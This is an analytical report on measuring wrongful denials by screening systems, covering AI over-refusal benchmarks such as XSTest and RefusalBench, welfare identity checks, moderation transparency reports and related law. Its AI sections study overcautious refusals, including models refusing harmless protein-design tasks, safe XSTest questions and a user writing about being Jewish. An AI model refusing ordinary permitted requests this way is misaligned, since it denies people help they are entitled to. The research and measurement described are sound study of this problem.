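Researchers test AI models with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, which has 250 of these questions, as the first test built for this purpose. The later OR-Bench has 80,000, most of them written by machine. Every refusal of such a question is a mistake, so researchers can measure the false positive rate as the share refused, without waiting for outcomes.

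A model's refusal rate on XSTest is its false positive rate for that set of questions, and ordinary users mostly ask easier ones, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that the model turns away one user in ten. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, added 11 defences against misuse to six open-weight models and found that refusals were consistently more common on XSTest than on 1,000 real questions from users.

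A set of 250 questions is also too small to detect rare mistakes, since a system that wrongly refused one such question in 1,000 would probably answer all 250.

The people who write the questions also decide what counts as harmless, and they choose clear cases. Anthropic blocks the security consultant's authorised break-in tests, but XSTest would not include a request like hers, because a stranger reading it could not tell it was legitimate.

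*RefusalBench* is meant to be closer to real work. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each with three versions that differ only in the target. In one task, the model must design a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Weidener and colleagues ran each version five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

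They also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, because a model can have a low refusal rate on harmless requests by refusing almost nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at these 15 requests. Ranking models only by how few harmless requests they refused would have made all three look better than they were.

The combined score for both errors is the share of risky versions refused minus the share of harmless versions refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, though it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting any better at refusing the risky tasks, so it must have been refusing more of the harmless ones.

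The score assumes that refusing the risky version is correct, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote. The researchers excluded such defensive uses from their 15 extra requests, but not from the main test.

Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models (99.8%) cited the same safety policy. Weidener and colleagues conclude that most came from a filter around the model, not from the model's own reasoning. A known-good test therefore has to go through the product customers use, because testing the bare model will miss most of these refusals.

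### Old test sets and new ones

Developers can train on a public test set, deliberately or not, and XSTest has been public for years. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) checked whether the old sets are still reliable. They had a model write new questions on sensitive but harmless subjects, based on Wikipedia articles, then compared the rankings of 20 models on these questions with their rankings on four older sets combined. On 200 of the new questions, two human annotators and the automated judge almost always agreed.

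The two rankings put 82% of all pairs of models in the same order. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Older test set | Agreement with the new questions |
|---|---|
| All four combined | 0.65 |
| OR-Bench | 0.60 |
| WildGuard's set | 0.44 |
| OK-Test | 0.38 |
| XSTest | −0.16 |

The figure for XSTest is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this study a model's rank on XSTest did not predict its rank on new questions. Deniz and colleagues suggest that XSTest measures a different aspect of the problem. It may also have become too familiar to developers, or too small to separate models that now refuse few of its questions.

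Refusal rates can differ between the old and new questions even when the ranking of models stays the same. Claude 4.5 refused about 18% of the old questions and 3% of the new ones, and Grok 4 refused about 12% and under 1%, while Claude 3.5 refused about a third of both. An operator can use the combined sets to choose between models but shouldn't treat the percentages as its own false positive rate. Refusals also concentrate in certain topics, which the averages hide. Models refused 16% of the harmless new questions about hate and discrimination, but only about 3% of those about illegal activities.

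People in the groups being discussed may get these refusals most often. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews. A related model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

### Do safer models refuse more?

The 2026 studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.84). In their tests, the Qwen 3.5 models handled 98–99% of harmful requests safely but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03).

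Part of the difference probably comes from the models. Al Hasan and Biswas included several small or older ones that do badly on both measures. Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B was below 1% on both. Their harmful prompts also came from public sets on which several models rarely fail, so the results can't reveal much of a correlation. The best and worst models were 48 points apart on Deniz and colleagues' new harmful prompts, compared with 14 on the older tests.

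The evidence is clearer on the narrower question for somebody setting a threshold, which is what happens when one model becomes stricter. Among the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, blocked the most harmful requests and often refused more harmless ones than any other defence. On Google's Gemma, it blocked every harmful request and refused over half of XSTest's safe questions.

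In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The table compares their strictest version with the published results of ThinkSafe, an earlier method that was used to train the same model to refuse harmful requests in general.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Safe XSTest questions refused |
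|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 2% |
| Trained only on refusals | 0.1% | 74% |
| ThinkSafe | 6% | 1% |

Training on refusals alone nearly eliminated unsafe answers but made the model almost useless for requests that sounded sensitive. ThinkSafe removed most of the unsafe answers without increasing refusals of harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, to the training data. Refusals of the harmless requests in new pairs fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%. So a lab that reports a safer model may have moved its threshold or improved its classifier, and telling which requires a test with known-good questions.

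### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Known-good test cases are harder to invent for a benefit system, because wrongful denials often result from problems with real people's documents, fingerprints and travel. Researchers can instead introduce a check in some places before others and compare what people receive.

India's largest welfare programme sells subsidised grain through local ration shops. When the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity by fingerprint, three economists arranged for the areas that went first to be chosen at random. The trial covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The check started early in 87 of them, and the other 45 served as the comparison. Interviewers asked households what they had received, so the results include people who went home with nothing and left no trace in the shop's records.

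The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce theft from the programme. It changed little for the average household, but just under a quarter of households had not linked an identity number to their ration card beforehand, and those households received about 10% less food. Averaged over all households, that loss is only about 2%, which even a large trial can miss. The economists found it because they looked separately at the group most likely to fail the check.

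The state then began using the shops' electronic records to cut deliveries to shops that should still have had grain in stock. Corruption fell, but families also received less food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. This later stage was not randomized, so the evidence on it is weaker than that on the fingerprint check. But a government that looked only at its grain bill would have counted the whole reduction as a saving.

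### Strict and lenient officials

When an office assigns cases in rotation, strict and lenient officials receive similar cases, so the difference in their decisions works like a let-through test, even though nobody planned an experiment.

Suppose a lenient examiner approves 70 of every 100 claims and a strict one approves 60. Later checks show that seven of the people the lenient examiner approved were ineligible, as were three of those the strict examiner approved. The lenient examiner's ten extra approvals therefore include four ineligible people and six eligible ones, so the strict examiner wrongly refuses at least six people in every 100.

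The economist Joseph Doyle used this method in 2007 to study child protection in Illinois, where investigators took cases in rotation and some removed children from home more often than others. Among children whose removal depended on which investigator they got, he found that those who stayed at home generally did better, with less delinquency and higher earnings. England lacked this kind of evidence after the death of Baby P.

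The method covers only the cases on which officials disagree, so it reveals nothing about people whom every official would refuse. It also assumes that the strict official is stricter with everyone. If he is stricter with the self-employed but more lenient with students, the subtraction combines the two groups.

An automated screen produces no such accidents, but its operator can create the same effect by applying a threshold of 75 to a random half of cases and 80 to the rest. Each case scoring from 75 to 79 then has a one in two chance of being let through, which makes this a let-through test for those scores.

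### People who never apply

None of these methods finds people who don't ask because they expect a refusal, since the system has no case to let through or review. Surveys can reach these people. Researchers ask a sample of households about their income and circumstances, work out how many qualify for a benefit, and compare that with the number who get it. For years, official British estimates have shown that roughly a third of the pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for people on low incomes, don't receive it.

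Some people who qualify for a benefit but don't enroll are put off by the checks, but others have never heard of it or think the sum too small to bother with. To separate these reasons, the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo ran an experiment with about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those told by letter that they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. So the paperwork deterred at least as many people as the lack of information did. The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help were somewhat better off than those who enrolled without them, so the number deterred is not a direct measure of hardship.

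Payment firms and AI companies have a version of this problem, since a blocked customer may stop coming. A let-through test can measure that too. A shop can take established customers whose payments it marked for blocking, choose at random whose payments to let through, and compare how much the two groups buy over the following year. If the blocked customers buy less, the block is the reason, because the groups were chosen by chance.

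## Reporting both errors and acting on them

American unemployment agencies audit their denials every year, but little has changed, probably because a bad result has almost no consequences for them. If an operator wants its audits and let-through tests to change anything, it has to report wrongful denials next to misses and decide beforehand what it will do about a bad figure.

### A specimen report

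The agency and figures in this example are invented. The agency pays a housing allowance, and in six months its screen checked 200,000 claims, stopped 4,000 and let 196,000 through.

| | Wrongful denials | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number | 600 (460 to 740) | 3,900 (2,200 to 5,600) |
| Share of decisions | 15% of 4,000 stopped claims | 2% of 196,000 paid claims |
| Share of claimants | 0.3% of 193,000 eligible people | 54% of 7,300 ineligible people |
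| How measured | Fresh review of 400 random stopped claims | Fresh review of 1,000 random paid claims |
| Reviewers couldn't tell | 20 of 400 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Among the self-employed | 35% of stopped claims | 4% of paid claims |
| Among everyone else | 10% of stopped claims | 1.5% of paid claims |
| Typical time to put right | 34 days | 7 months |
| Level that triggers a review | 12% of stopped claims | 3% of paid claims |

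Each error is reported with two denominators so that nobody can quote only the more convenient one. A claim counts as a wrongful denial if the agency stopped it for 34 days and then restored it. If all 20 unsettled cases were wrongful, the wrongful share would be 20% instead of 15%.

The breakdown by group would probably change what the agency does next. The screen does worse on self-employed people in both columns, so moving their threshold would only reduce one error by increasing the other. The agency needs better information about irregular earnings to reduce both.

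The report also needs a log of changes to the threshold:

| Date | Change | Reason | Expected effect per month | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Flag absences over 8 weeks, not 12 | A gang claimed for tenants who had left the country | Stops 25 more ineligible claims and 40 more eligible ones | 3 May |
| 3 May | Back to 12 weeks | No new cases linked to the gang since March | Undoes the February change | No end date |

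Whoever proposed the February change had to estimate how many eligible people it would hurt, and the next audit can check the estimate.

### Deciding beforehand what happens

The invented agency found that 15% of its stopped claims were wrong, above its limit of 12%, so it has to review the screen. The rule uses the estimate, not the low end of the range, which is 11.5%. If the whole range had to be above the limit, the agency could avoid reviews by reading fewer files, because a smaller sample gives a wider range. This rule sometimes causes false alarms. If the true share were 10%, a sample of 400 would still set off a review about one time in ten.

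An operator can derive a second trigger from how bad it considers each error. If it regards a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful denial, it should stop only claims with more than a 25% chance of being ineligible. So if an audit finds that more than three-quarters of the claims just past the threshold were eligible, the threshold is too strict by the operator's own standard.

The American government already has triggers like these for money it pays out wrongly. The White House budget office (OMB, 2021) requires a programme to estimate its improper payments every year once they are likely to exceed $100 million, or both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending. A programme over that line must have a plan to correct them, and its duties grow with each consecutive year that it breaks the rules. Senior managers also set a "tolerable rate" to allow for errors that would be too expensive or too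 damaging to the programme to prevent. The same rules could apply to wrongful denials, but they don't guarantee compliance. GAO's *Improper Payments* found that only 12 of the 24 largest agencies fully complied in fiscal year 2024.

Appeals can provide an early warning of too many wrongful removals, with little effort. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that promises to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong. If it makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them (4.7%) on appeal, it has broken its promise, however few users appealed, unless more than 36% of those reversals did not correct real mistakes. The warning can come before all the appeals are in, because the platform passes 3% when about 64% of the successful ones have arrived. All three researchers work at Meta, and their argument is theoretical and has not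 been tested on real data.

Medicare Advantage shows how the method might fall short. Insurers reversed about 9% of their 2024 denials on appeal. That would have exceeded a 5% limit, unless nearly half of the reversals came from missing paperwork, which is quite possible. Staying under the limit wouldn't show that a system works well either, because a low number of reversals may only mean that few people appealed.

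End dates limit how far a series of incidents can push a threshold. In the earlier example, ten tightenings of a fifth each lowered a threshold from 4.8% to 0.5%. If an incident happens every two months and each tightening lasts three, at most two tightenings are in force at once, and the threshold never falls below about 3.1%. An operator still under attack can renew a tightening, but it should log the renewal as a new change.

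Finally, a named person has to be responsible for wrongful denials. Most operators have a fraud or security team that is responsible for misses, and Anthropic ranks bypasses by severity, but general customer service often handles wrongly refused customers. The person needs a budget for audits, access to the files, and a say in whether a tightening continues. Without those powers, she would mainly serve as a scapegoat, one of the ways of avoiding blame that Weaver listed. She will also tend to favour a loose threshold, just as the fraud team favours a strict one, so one manager above both should sign the report.

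### What platforms must publish in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to use a common template, publish within two months of the end of each reporting period, keep reports public for five years and mark any corrected version.

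The first reports on the template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected them from the eight largest social networks. These are the overall figures from five of them, with the platforms' "precision" turned into a wrong-denial share:

| Platform | Removals that were wrong | Rule-breaking content caught | Accuracy |
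|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4% | 52% | 100% |
| Instagram | 3% | 73% | 100% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 95% | 84% |
| TikTok | 2.4% | 94% | 92% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 14% | 0.15% | 99% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, so a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. It is also hard to believe that YouTube's system catches 0.15% of rule-breaking user content when the company reports 99.96% for ads, so the two numbers may measure different things.

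Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts. They imply about 64 wrongful removals and 53 misses for every 1,000 posts rightly removed. With at least 1,000 right decisions for those 117 wrong ones, accuracy would be at least 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%.

Meta's figures are hard to reconcile with its worldwide report for the third quarter of 2025, which put the share of removals that were wrong at just under 10% on Facebook and just under 13% on Instagram. The two reports cover different regions and periods and may count different removals, but a reader can't tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

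Even the number of removals is uncertain. TikTok reported about 259 million removals and other restrictions made on its own initiative under its own rules, but the EU's public database, to which platforms send each decision, holds about 169 million. A 2.4% error rate would mean about 6 million mistakes by TikTok's count and 4 million by the database's. Excluding ads, YouTube reported 30 million such actions, while the database has 170,000. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports* promotes the reporting template as an easy way to compare how much platforms moderate, but Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with any large comparison.

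The rules also have two gaps. The law doesn't define accuracy, so, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that weren't overturned on appeal. It could then improve the figure by rejecting more appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform that reports a bad figure hasn't broken a commitment.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

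The EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems to declare each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those that lenders use to judge creditworthiness. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has delayed the deadline for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers has until August 2028.

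In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment only postponed the problem. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably not want it to require a paired report.

When the duties take effect, they will help agencies and banks more than the people these institutions refuse, because instructions for use go to the buyer. A benefit agency could ask the maker for both error rates before it signs a contract. But a rate measured on the maker's own test cases can differ greatly from the rate for the agency's real claimants. The Act also exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its credit scoring category, so the bank that declines Anna's payment will not have to give anyone an accuracy figure under that category.

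### Wrongful refusals in American law

American law on improper payments mostly leaves out wrongful refusals, because a family that is refused receives no payment. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116–117* (2020) defines an improper payment as one that the government shouldn't have made or that it made in the wrong amount, "including an overpayment or underpayment".

OMB's 2021 guidance classifies only money that a programme has paid out, so it excludes refused claims, as SNAP's payment error rate does. One sentence in the guidance, though, describes underpayments more broadly, as cases where people didn't receive money they were entitled to.

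Under a 2002 law, OMB once told agencies that underpayments included "inappropriate denials of payment or service", and a glossary from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still contains the phrase. Restoring the phrase to the guidance would not be enough, because agencies would also have to sample their refusals, as the unemployment programme does in its separate audit.

GAO puts improper payments at about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, of which $153 billion were overpayments and $10 billion underpayments. Another $14 billion were payments that agencies couldn't classify for lack of documents. These count against a programme in compliance tests. The same rule would suit unresolved denials, such as the 1.8 million tax returns the IRS had flagged but not resolved by late 2024, because operators would then gain nothing by leaving cases open.

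### How the figures go wrong

The easiest way to understate wrongful denials is to call them delays. A report that counted only final refusals would have left out nearly all the families whose child benefit HMRC wrongly stopped. An AI company could likewise describe switching a user to a weaker model as routing. The remedy is to decide, before the reporting period begins, how long a delay must last to count as a denial. For a benefit, one missed payment is a reasonable limit.

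Operators can also lower their reported error rate by choosing a larger denominator. If the invented agency ran its screen over another 200,000 claimants it had no reason to suspect, and stopped none of them, its false positive rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, but the same 600 people would have lost their allowance. OMB tells agencies not to group activities in a way that hides large errors. Agarwal and colleagues want operators to publish the exact population along with the target, so they can't quietly change it later.

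Targets can be abused too, because an operator that has to publish one will be tempted to set one it is sure to meet. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring operators to publish the target their managers actually use and to explain every revision.

Outsiders can't check most published figures. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile theirs. But an inspector with access to the files could check for errors with little work. If one in ten of the denials that the agency's reviewers upheld was wrong, rereading 50 of them would almost certainly reveal at least one mistake.

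### Do published thresholds help attackers?

Operators often object that openness teaches criminals how to get through, and for simple rules they are right. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so criminals split their money into smaller deposits, and Congress later made the splitting itself a crime. A parent who had emigrated and knew that HMRC looked for absences of over 12 weeks could avoid detection by flying back every 11 weeks. The public version of the specimen log should therefore give the reason, the dates and the expected effects but leave out the number of weeks. An inspector should get the full version.

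A score is harder to exploit. Stripe's default limit of 75 is public, but a thief doesn't see his score, so he can't easily aim for 74.

An agency reveals less by publishing its error rates than by publishing its rules. Someone who learns that 15% of the claims an agency stopped were legitimate still doesn't know how to avoid being stopped. The Treasury's inspector general published the error rates of the IRS's identity-theft filters and redacted only which group of returns had lost its exemption.

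Figures on misses are more dangerous to publish than figures on wrongful denials, especially when broken down by group. A fraudster could learn from the specimen report that he is more likely to succeed if he says he is self-employed. An operator could reasonably publish that row a year late or show it only to an inspector. Figures on wrongful denials seldom need such protection. If an AI company admitted that it blocks 60% of harmless virology questions, an attacker would learn only that it guards virology closely, which he could find out by asking a few questions.
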